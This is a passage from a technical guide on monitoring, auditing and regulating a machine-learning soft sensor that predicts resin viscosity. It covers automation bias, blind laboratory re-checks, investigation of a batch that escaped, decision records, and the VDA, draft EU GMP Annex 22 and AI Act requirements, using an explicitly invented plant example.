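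*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study that suggests why a good display may not be enough. Confidence scores made people more selective about which recommendations they accepted, but their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases that the AI found difficult. Likewise, a second opinion on batch B adds little if the reviewer sees only the readings that the soft sensor has already used. A laboratory test or a call to the raw-material supplier adds new information.

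### Automation bias and blind re-checks

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. If accepting a resin batch takes one click and holding it takes a form, the extra effort discourages reviewers from holding a bad batch, and accepting a bad batch is more expensive than holding a good one.

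Explanations can make the bias worse. Senoner and colleagues repeated their experiment with 113 radiologists and chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the radiologists overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions with heatmaps and 57.7% without them. Uncertainty displays can also lead people to check less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of answers from language models, people who saw one type of uncertainty display clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information.

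Blind re-checks can reveal such errors. The plant sends a random sample of accepted batches to the laboratory without telling the technician the prediction or the decision. A technician who knows the prediction was 450 may repeat a test that gives 487 until the value looks right, but would not repeat one that gives 452. For visual inspection, a second person can judge some products without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first person's decision. If people find clearly more defects without the recommendation, the recommendation is biasing them.

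If the resin line re-checks one accepted batch in ten, it runs about 2.4 extra tests a day, which cost about 480 euros. These re-checks mainly measure prediction errors and coverage among accepted batches. They are a poor way to stop bad batches because they miss nine out of ten. As with the uncertainty wrapper, showing that fewer than 1% of accepted batches are bad takes 299 good results in a row, or about four months of re-checks. The argument for blind re-checks is based on reasoning like this, not on a factory trial.

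How managers present re-checks may matter too. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers whose use of AI recommendations was visible to others relied on them less, but did not get better at judging when to rely on them. The AI raised their accuracy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 23.8 for the other workers. Overriding 14% of the recommendations at random would have had almost the same effect. Managers should therefore present re-checks as a test of the system, not as a rating of the reviewers.

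### Batch D turns out too thick

Batch D had a predicted viscosity of 450 mPa·s, and the plant accepted it under the 90% rule. In a blind re-check, the laboratory measured 487 mPa·s, which is 7 above the upper limit and 37 above the prediction. This result exceeds the 483.3 mPa·s needed to prove a violation, so ordinary measurement error is unlikely to explain it. The laboratory should still test a retained sample, because somebody may have mixed up the first one.

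Before looking for a cause, the plant blocks any drums of batch D still in the warehouse and tells the customer about any that have left. It then searches its decision records for batches with the same raw-material lot and the same model version. If every batch from that lot is thicker than predicted by as much as batch D was, those with predictions above 443 would be out of specification, so the plant should hold and test them first. Batch A, predicted at 445, would be at 482 if it came from that lot.

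Selecting batches by model version gives a much larger set. A version that has run for 30 days has accepted about 700 batches, too many to test them all. The engineers can instead review the roughly 70 re-check results from those 30 days and widen the containment if the errors have grown.

D's error of 37 is larger than all 99 calibration errors, so its conformal p-value is 0.01. That justifies an inquiry but does not prove drift. Even if nothing has changed, about one re-check in 100 will have an error larger than all the calibration errors, or one every six weeks at 2.4 re-checks a day. The p-value would be even weaker evidence of drift if a customer complaint had revealed the problem, because complaints concern bad batches. Any batch predicted at 450 that turns out to be above 480 has an error of more than 30, so a low p-value is practically certain, whatever the cause.

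### Finding the cause

The engineers first recalculate the prediction from the stored readings and model version. If they don't get 450 again, they have a software or data problem. If they do, there are six main explanations to check:

| Cause | Evidence for it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated miss | Similar batches have ordinary errors | None to the model, but keep counting misses |
| Drift | Errors have moved in one direction since a certain date | Find the physical cause, then repair or retrain |
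| Bad sensor | A second instrument disagrees | Repair it and recalculate all affected predictions |
| Missing variable | Large errors coincide with something the model does not receive, such as humidity | Measure it and add it to the model |
| Wrong threshold | The interval was valid, but the rule accepted too much risk | Change the level or the guard band |
| Ignored flag | The record shows a flag and a release | Find out why the reviewer overruled it |

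More than one explanation can be true, but batch D had no flag, which rules out the last explanation. The threshold was already wrong before batch D. The earlier estimate for the 90% rule was 3.3 escapes per 1,000 batches, or one every 12 to 13 days, so an escape like D was to be expected.

The choice of a new threshold is less clear. The 99% rule would have caught D, but the rule based on the normal curve would not. If the normal curve is right, an error of 37 or more in either direction occurs about once in 1,300 batches. One such batch is a reason to check whether large errors are more common than the curve implies, but it isn't enough evidence to tell.

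To distinguish a single miss from a change in the process, the engineers test ten other batches chosen at random from the same lot. They must leave D out of the average error, because D's large error is why they chose this lot. If individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 11 mPa·s, the average of ten has a standard deviation of about 3.5 mPa·s. An average of 2 mPa·s would suggest that D was a single miss, and an average of 15 mPa·s would suggest that the material was the cause. Batches from one lot often share part of their error, so the engineers should also compare the average with those of earlier lots.

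When no one acts on a flag, the plant should find out why. If the reviewer had seen 20 false flags that week, more training would not help much, and the plant should reduce the false flags. If the reviewer wanted to hold the batch but could not reach the shift leader, the plant should change who may decide to hold a batch.

### Corrective action

Factories can handle a wrong prediction with the procedures they already use for defects. Car makers and their suppliers commonly use 8D, named after its eight disciplines. A team describes the problem, contains it, finds the root cause, chooses and implements a correction, and prevents a recurrence. Makers of medicines and medical devices use corrective and preventive action (CAPA), which also covers problems that have not happened yet.

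For batch D, the report has to explain both why the resin was too thick and why the system accepted it. The answers may lie in different departments, since a supplier may have changed the material, while the plant's own engineers chose the 90% rule. If the report covers only the supplier, the next unusual material will pass in the same way, and if it covers only the rule, the plant will catch the thick resin but keep making it.

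Both procedures also require evidence that the correction works, and a period without escapes is weak evidence. At a rate of 3.3 escapes per 1,000 batches, 300 batches in a row contain no escape 37% of the time even without a correction. It takes about 900 batches to bring that chance down to 5%, and the laboratory would have to test all of them, because an untested escape would be counted as a good batch. Measuring prediction errors gives an answer sooner. The engineers can also run the corrected model on stored data from several hundred past batches to check that fixing D has not made the others worse.

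### Why discovered failures should not go straight into the calibration set

Adding every discovered failure to the calibration set after an escape, but none of the successes, would gradually harm the calibration. Adding batch D alone would change little, because the 90% interval would use the 91st smallest of 100 errors instead of the 90th smallest of 99.

Suppose the plant adds ten failures to the set, all with errors above 31 mPa·s. The set now has 109 batches, and the rule selects the 99th smallest error (110 × 0.90 = 99). The 99 original errors are all smaller than the new ones, so the rule selects the largest original error, 31 mPa·s. The interval labelled 90% is now the same as the old 99% interval, and under the earlier assumptions the plant would test 301 of 1,000 batches instead of 11. Wider intervals may be the right choice at these costs, but the plant should widen them by raising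 the stated level, because adding failures makes the width depend on how many failures people happened to find.

Selective additions to the training data can also bias the model. If the plant adds only batches that were thicker than predicted, the retrained model will tend to predict values that are too high for ordinary batches with similar readings.

Batch D can still go into the calibration set because a random re-check found it, but it should go in with all the other re-checks from the same period, good and bad. Removing it as an outlier would make the intervals too narrow, unless the engineers have found and repaired a cause that can't return. The plant tests every batch that the rule sends to the laboratory but re-checks only one in ten of the accepted batches, so each re-checked batch should count ten times as much as one the rule sent. A batch found through a complaint can't be weighted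 correctly, because the chance of finding it is unknown. It belongs in the investigation file and in a separate set of difficult cases that the engineers use to test every new model.

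## What to record and how to audit it

The engineers could recalculate batch D's prediction and search for related batches because the plant had stored a decision record for every batch. An auditor who took no part in a decision can use the same records to check it months later, but only if each record contains everything that influenced the decision, as it stood at the time.

### The record for batch B

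These entries are invented, like the rest of the resin example. The plant was still using the 90% rule.

| Field | Entry for batch B |
|---|---|
| Time of prediction | 09:00 |
| Inputs | All sensor readings as the model received them, raw-material lot, supplier |
| Model | Version 1.0, with the fingerprint of its file |
| Calibration set | Version 1.0: 99 batches, 90th smallest error 18 mPa·s |
| Prediction | 468 mPa·s |
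| Interval | 450 to 486 at a stated coverage of 90% |
| Deviation check | T² 3.6 (limit 11.8), SPE 2.4 (limit 6.0), no flag |
| Rule | Version 1.0, specification 400 to 480: test, because the interval crosses the upper limit |
| Action and reviewer | Sent to the laboratory at 09:02 by operator 12, no override |
| Laboratory result | 474 mPa·s at 13:05, with the viscometer's number |
| Final decision | Released at 13:20 by process engineer 07, because 474 is below the acceptance limit of 476.7 |

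If a plant stored only the prediction and the final action, its record for this batch would show "468" and "released", and it would look as if the plant had shipped doubtful resin without testing it.

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from the contents of a file. If anybody changes the file, the code no longer matches. The system adds the last two entries four hours after the others, which it must not change. The times matter because an interval is a prediction only if the system calculated it before the laboratory result.

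Engineers sometimes correct old data, for instance after discovering that a thermometer has been reading 2 degrees too high. The correction belongs in a new entry, with the original value left in place, because the model used that value. Data protection law may require the plant to delete personal data before it deletes the record, so the plant can replace reviewers' names with numbers and keep the list of names separately.

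The plant should keep each record for at least as long as a customer can complain about the batch. The German car industry association VDA has a separate volume on documented information and retention, and its quality management centre expected to publish the revised edition in July 2026 (VDA QMC, 2026).

### Replaying a sample

The auditor first draws a random sample of batches from the production list, because a sample from the record database would miss every batch without a stored record. If 59 randomly chosen batches all have complete, reproducible records, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all batches would fail the same check.

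For each batch, the auditor loads the recorded model version, runs it on the recorded readings and compares the results with the stored ones. Batch B should give a prediction of 468, an interval of 450 to 486, no flag and a laboratory test. Different computers may round differently, so the auditor and the plant should agree beforehand on a tolerance, such as 0.1 mPa·s. Some methods, such as Monte Carlo dropout, draw random numbers for each prediction, so the auditor can reproduce their output only if the system also stored the seed, the number that starts the random sequence.

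The way a replay fails helps to locate the problem:

- If the fingerprint doesn't match, somebody changed the model without giving it a new version number.
- If the fingerprint matches but the prediction differs, the cause is probably in the surrounding software, such as a new step that converts the readings.
- If the prediction matches but the plant's sensor archive contains different readings, somebody altered one of the two, or the data changed on the way from the sensor to the model.

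The auditor checks the interval separately by sorting the 99 stored calibration errors and looking up the 90th. If it is 21 instead of 18, the width in use did not come from this calibration set, and somebody may have entered a narrower one by hand.

Retraining the model from the 200 stored batches is a stricter test. If the retrained model differs, either the stored data or settings are not the ones the engineers used, or the training is not reproducible.

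### Recomputing coverage

The auditor then recalculates coverage from the individual laboratory results, using the acceptance test described earlier, rather than accepting the figure on the plant's dashboard. That figure can be wrong even when every laboratory result is correct, because the plant tests some batches more often than others.

Suppose the plant has switched to the 99% rule. In a month with 720 batches, it sends 220 to the laboratory, accepts 500 and re-checks 50 of those at random. The intervals contain the result for 216 of the 220 tested batches and for 47 of the 50 re-checked ones. A simple count gives 263 out of 270, or 97.4%. But each re-checked batch represents ten accepted ones, so the correct estimate is (216 + 470)/720, or 95.3%. The estimate for accepted batches alone is 94%. Fifty re-checks give only a rough estimate, but if true coverage among accepted batches were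 99%, three or more misses would occur in only about one month in 70.

If the auditor's figure differs from the plant's, the plant may have left out results. The auditor should compare the re-checks ordered with the results received. If eight of 50 results are missing, somebody may have thrown away values that looked implausible, which are the most likely to lie outside their intervals.

### Flags and overrides

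The auditor checks the flags by searching all records, because software can do this as quickly as checking a sample. Every flagged batch should have been on hold until an engineer found the cause, and the shipping times show whether it was. If a drum of batch C left the warehouse at 09:40 and an engineer released the batch at 10:00, the hold was recorded in the database but not enforced.

Too few flags are also suspicious. If the resin line's limits wrongly flag 2% of ordinary batches, a month of 720 batches should produce about 14 flags. The chance of getting none is less than one in a million, so a month without flags almost certainly means the detector was switched off or somebody raised its limits.

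An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the rule. The auditor looks at how often overrides happen, who makes them, the reasons given and how the batches turned out. If one engineer released 20 held batches within a minute each and always gave "OK" as the reason, the review was probably a formality. If several reviewers overrule the same kind of flag for the same good reason, the limit may be wrong.

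The plant should send every batch released by an override to the laboratory, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the reviewers were right. A few good results prove little, because even if all of 12 such batches meet the specification, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

### Tracing thresholds to their approval

Every number that can change a decision needs an approval with a name, a date and a reason. On the resin line, these include the 90% level, the half-width of 18, the limits of 11.8 and 6.0 for the deviation flag, the specification limits and the re-check rate of one in ten. The auditor compares each approved value with the one in the running software and then reads the reason.

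Only this last step would have exposed the mistake behind batch D, because the batch had a reproducible prediction and no flag, nobody overruled the rule, and one miss would not show up in the coverage figure. But the approval for the 90% level should include a cost calculation, and at the resin line's costs the acceptable risk is only 1% for each untested batch. The auditor would find either no calculation or one that contradicts the 90% level.

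These checks require statistics as well as knowledge of quality systems. VDA QMC's *AI Competencies by Role* (2026) lists the competencies needed by auditors of quality management systems. They include ISO 42001, the standard for AI management systems, the audit methods of ISO 19011, and the usual car-industry standards. They also include a basic understanding of statistics and model evaluation. That may not be enough to weight re-checks correctly, so the auditor may need a data specialist who did not help build the system.

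### What a complete record cannot prove

A decision can pass all these checks and still be wrong. If a thermometer sticks at a normal value, the record contains a false temperature, and the replay reproduces the wrong prediction. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the model file since the system stored it, but not that the model predicts well.

A constant viscometer error does not show up in the coverage figure, because the calibration results contain the same error. For accepted batches that nobody tested, the record contains a prediction but no test result. The record also shows the reviewer's decision and the time, but not whether the reviewer looked at the interval before clicking.

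An auditor needs evidence from outside the database to close some of these gaps. A second thermometer can confirm the first, another laboratory can measure retained samples, and the auditor can sit beside a reviewer for a shift. None of these checks can show what would have happened to a batch if the plant had treated it differently.

### VDA's recommendations

VDA's volume on AI in quality management is a voluntary recommendation, and the March 2026 edition is a draft. VDA QMC's *Current Yellow Volumes* lists it as open for feedback until 30 June 2026. In June, VDA QMC expected the final edition in the fourth quarter.

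A company that follows the volume first assigns its project to a risk class, from AIQM-1 (low) to AIQM-3 (high). The company rates seven groups of risks, including financial loss, lack of transparency and product safety, and the highest rating applies to the whole project. The car industry uses the term "special characteristics" for features that need extra control because they can affect matters such as safety or legal compliance. If viscosity is one of the customer's special characteristics, the resin line is in AIQM-3 whatever its other ratings.

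The class determines which requirements the company has to assess. These six matter most for an audit:

| Requirement | AIQM-1 | AIQM-2 | AIQM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data stored unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reproducible training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calibrated model uncertainty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change process with a way back to the previous version | No | Yes | Yes |
| Versioned documentation of data, model and software | No | No | Yes |
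| Verification results for every version | No | No | Yes |

A plant in AIQM-2 that meets only the requirements for its class does not have to document which versions it used, so it could have well-calibrated intervals but no reliable way to replay a decision. VDA recommends that companies also look at the requirements for higher classes, and any plant that wants to replay its decisions should adopt the versioning requirement. An unmet requirement does not rule out using the system, but the company has to assess the remaining risk and decide what to do about it. The company also designs its own approval procedure.

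VDA recommends setting thresholds below which a person re-checks the model's output, and documenting the uncertainty assessment for audits. The resin line does both when it sends batch B to the laboratory and stores the interval.

For predictive process control, VDA adds that the system should intervene automatically only after a prediction crosses a threshold and a person agrees and gives a reason. This is practical for a line that makes one batch an hour, but impossible for a controller that acts every second. VDA includes automatic adjustment of the power source in its welding example, but does not explain how a person would consent to each change. To reconcile consent with fast control, an engineer could approve a range of adjustments in advance, such as solvent changes of up to 1% per batch, and the system could request approval before exceeding that range.

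### Draft Annex 22 for medicine makers

The EU plans to add an annex on AI, Annex 22, to its good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicine makers. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* covered this annex together with revisions of Annex 11, on computerised systems, and Chapter 4, on documentation.

The consultation on Annex 22 closed on 7 October 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide from an AI vendor. European Pharmaceutical Review expected the final version in 2026 but warned that this might change. A second IntuitionLabs guide, updated on 19 October 2026, still treats the annex as a draft. The software vendor Scilife points out that manufacturers have to apply Annex 11 until Annex 22 takes effect. Annex 11 was last substantively revised in 2011, long before most plants used machine learning.

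The draft, published as PIC/S's *Annex 22* by an association of medicines inspectorates, covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A soft sensor that helps to release a medicine would be one of them. Three of its provisions concern uncertainty and drift:

- When testing a model, the system should log the confidence score of every prediction, where applicable.
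- If the score is very low, the manufacturer should consider letting the model return "undecided" instead of an unreliable answer.
- In operation, the manufacturer should regularly check whether the inputs are still within the range for which it intended the model, and define measures of drift.

The first provision applies only to testing, so a plant could comply fully by logging scores before launch and still have none for a batch that fails a year later. The decision record therefore has to go further than the draft and include scores from after launch. The resin line already has two forms of "undecided", testing a batch and holding it.

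People who train the model should not have had access to the test data. If a small company can't arrange this, someone who has had access may work on the training only together with a colleague who hasn't. The manufacturer should also record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times, because if the team tested many versions, the one it picked may have scored best by chance.

The draft also excludes models that may give different outputs for identical inputs. This does not rule out a Gaussian process, which is probabilistic but always returns the same mean and variance for the same readings. Monte Carlo dropout that draws new random numbers for each prediction would be excluded. Storing a seed fixes this only if the system uses that same seed for every prediction.

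These exclusions may change. The European Medicines Agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert input, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency was reassessing the ban on dynamic and probabilistic models in critical uses.

Scilife reports that the US FDA sent a manufacturer a warning letter in April 2026 with a separate subsection on the inappropriate use of AI. The case concerned documents written with AI, so it doesn't indicate how the agency would judge a soft sensor or its intervals.

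### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act's logging and human oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Most soft sensors are not high-risk, because the law classifies systems by purpose rather than technology.

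A process model is high-risk in two main cases. In the first, it is a safety component of a product that certain EU product laws cover, such as pressure equipment, and that product needs an independent conformity assessment. In the second, Annex III of the Act lists the model's use. For critical infrastructure, Annex III lists safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. That list does not include ordinary resin plants.

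The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed these duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), the provisional agreement in May narrowed the term "safety component" so that functions that only assist users or optimise performance are not automatically high-risk, as long as their failure does not endanger health or safety. The table applies these rules to some possible uses.

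| Use of the model | High-risk under the AI Act? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates viscosity to release resin | No | |
| Adjusts the solvent feed, with a separate safety system | No, if its failure creates no danger | |
| Triggers a shutdown as a safety component of independently assessed pressure equipment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Acts as a safety component in a public gas supply | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
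| Rates reviewers by their overrides | Probably, as a use in employment | 2 December 2027 |

The last row is easy to overlook. Decision records contain each reviewer's overrides and response times, and a manager might want to use an AI system to rank employees on these measures. Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so the ranking software could be high-risk even though the soft sensor is not.

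VDA's volume gives a misleading example of how companies might word a classification. In the example, a system that automatically sorts out scrap is high-risk under Annex III, but Annex III has no entry for product quality. VDA stresses that the volume does not replace a legal assessment. A company whose system is high-risk needs a quality management system under Article 17, and DIN (2026) lists a European standard for this purpose, EN 18286, in a September 2026 edition.

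Under the May agreement, the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission can instead add requirements for AI under the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. That regulation already requires records for software that performs a safety function. Data on the software's safety-related decisions must remain available for one year, and the log of interventions and new safety software versions for five years. Machine-learning components that change their own behaviour and perform safety functions also need an independent assessment.

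A soft sensor that estimates viscosity performs no safety function, so these requirements do not apply to it. They would apply if the resin maker let it delay an emergency shutdown, and the plant would then have a legal problem as well as the technical one described earlier.

### Who approves a retrained model

VDA and the draft Annex 22 disagree most clearly about retraining. In its example for predictive process control, VDA divides changes into three classes:

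| Class | Change | Before it goes live |
|---|---|---|
| A | Retraining with new data | Documentation, no new approval |
| B | New inputs or thresholds | Documentation, test and expert review |
| C | New type of model or wider use | Documentation, test and more extensive review |

The draft Annex 22 allows only frozen models in critical uses. A manufacturer can still retrain a model offline and freeze it again, but someone has to evaluate every change, decide whether the model needs a new test, and fully justify any decision not to test it. Under VDA's class A, new weights can go into use without anyone having decided whether the model needs a new test.

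The same VDA volume has stricter rules for optical inspection. A change to the model's weights is also in class A there, but the plant has to prove the system's capability again if the change affects the inspection results. Retraining nearly always affects some results.

Class A is also a poor fit for a system with prediction intervals. If engineers retrain and recalibrate the resin model and the 90th smallest error falls from 18 to 15 mPa·s, the plant will accept predictions from 415 to 465 instead of 418 to 462. It will then ship a batch predicted at 464 that it would have tested the day before. Retraining has changed a threshold, which is a class B change. The same applies to adaptive conformal inference, which changes the interval after every result. A cautious reader of the draft Annex 22 would treat such intervals as part of a model that learns during use, even if the prediction formula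 stays frozen.

The argument for class A is that it allows faster model updates. In the Merck study, retraining every five batches worked best, and a full approval every ten days would be hard to sustain. Running a full test that often would be even harder. At 2.4 re-checks a day, the resin line needs 83 days to collect 200 new results, so it could test and replace its model about four times a year.

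A workable compromise is to approve the retraining procedure once, as a class B or C change, and to set conditions that every new version must meet:

1. The engineers calibrate the interval on results that they did not use for training.
2. The new half-width is within an approved range.
3. No prediction for a fixed set of past batches moves by more than an approved amount, such as 5 mPa·s, without an explanation.
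4. The new version does no worse than the old one on the separate set of difficult cases.
5. A named person confirms that no fault, such as a worn pump, explains the change in the data.

If a version fails any condition, the old one stays in use. The first four checks can run automatically, and the fifth takes an engineer perhaps an hour. This procedure satisfies class A and adds the evaluation that class A lacks. An inspector might not accept it under the draft Annex 22, because five new results are too few for a meaningful test and the manufacturer would have to justify relying mainly on old data. For a resin maker, which the annex doesn't cover, this compromise seems better than either extreme. For critical uses in drug manufacturing, retraining less often and running a full test each time is safer while the annex remains a draft.

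### Whether a raw confidence score is enough

Logging a raw confidence score, one not yet compared with real results, would satisfy the wording of the draft Annex 22, which does not require the score to be calibrated. But the manufacturer also has to set an appropriate threshold for using predictions, and it can't justify one without knowing how often the model is right at a given score.

Suppose an inspection model accepts 1,000 batches with a score of at least 99%, and laboratory tests show that 30 are bad. The error rate is 3%, but it would be at most 1% if the scores were accurate. At the resin line's costs, accepting a batch with such a score costs 600 euros on average, while testing it would have cost 200. An auditor who saw only the logged scores would not have found the problem.

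VDA comes closer to solving this. From AIQM-2 upwards, it asks companies to calibrate the model so that it reflects uncertainty correctly, and to check the calibration regularly. It names methods such as Platt scaling, which fits a curve to convert raw scores into observed frequencies. VDA also states that a confidence score is not a measured value, so a plant cannot use it as a quantitative characteristic to prove that an inspection process is capable.

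Most of the methods VDA names are for models that choose between categories. A soft sensor that predicts viscosity often has no confidence score. The equivalent is a prediction interval and the coverage the plant has measured on later batches. Recording both would serve the purpose of either text better than recording a raw score, because an auditor can compare the stated coverage with the laboratory results.

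The interval alone would not have stopped batch C, so the plant also has to record the deviation check result for every batch, including unflagged ones.
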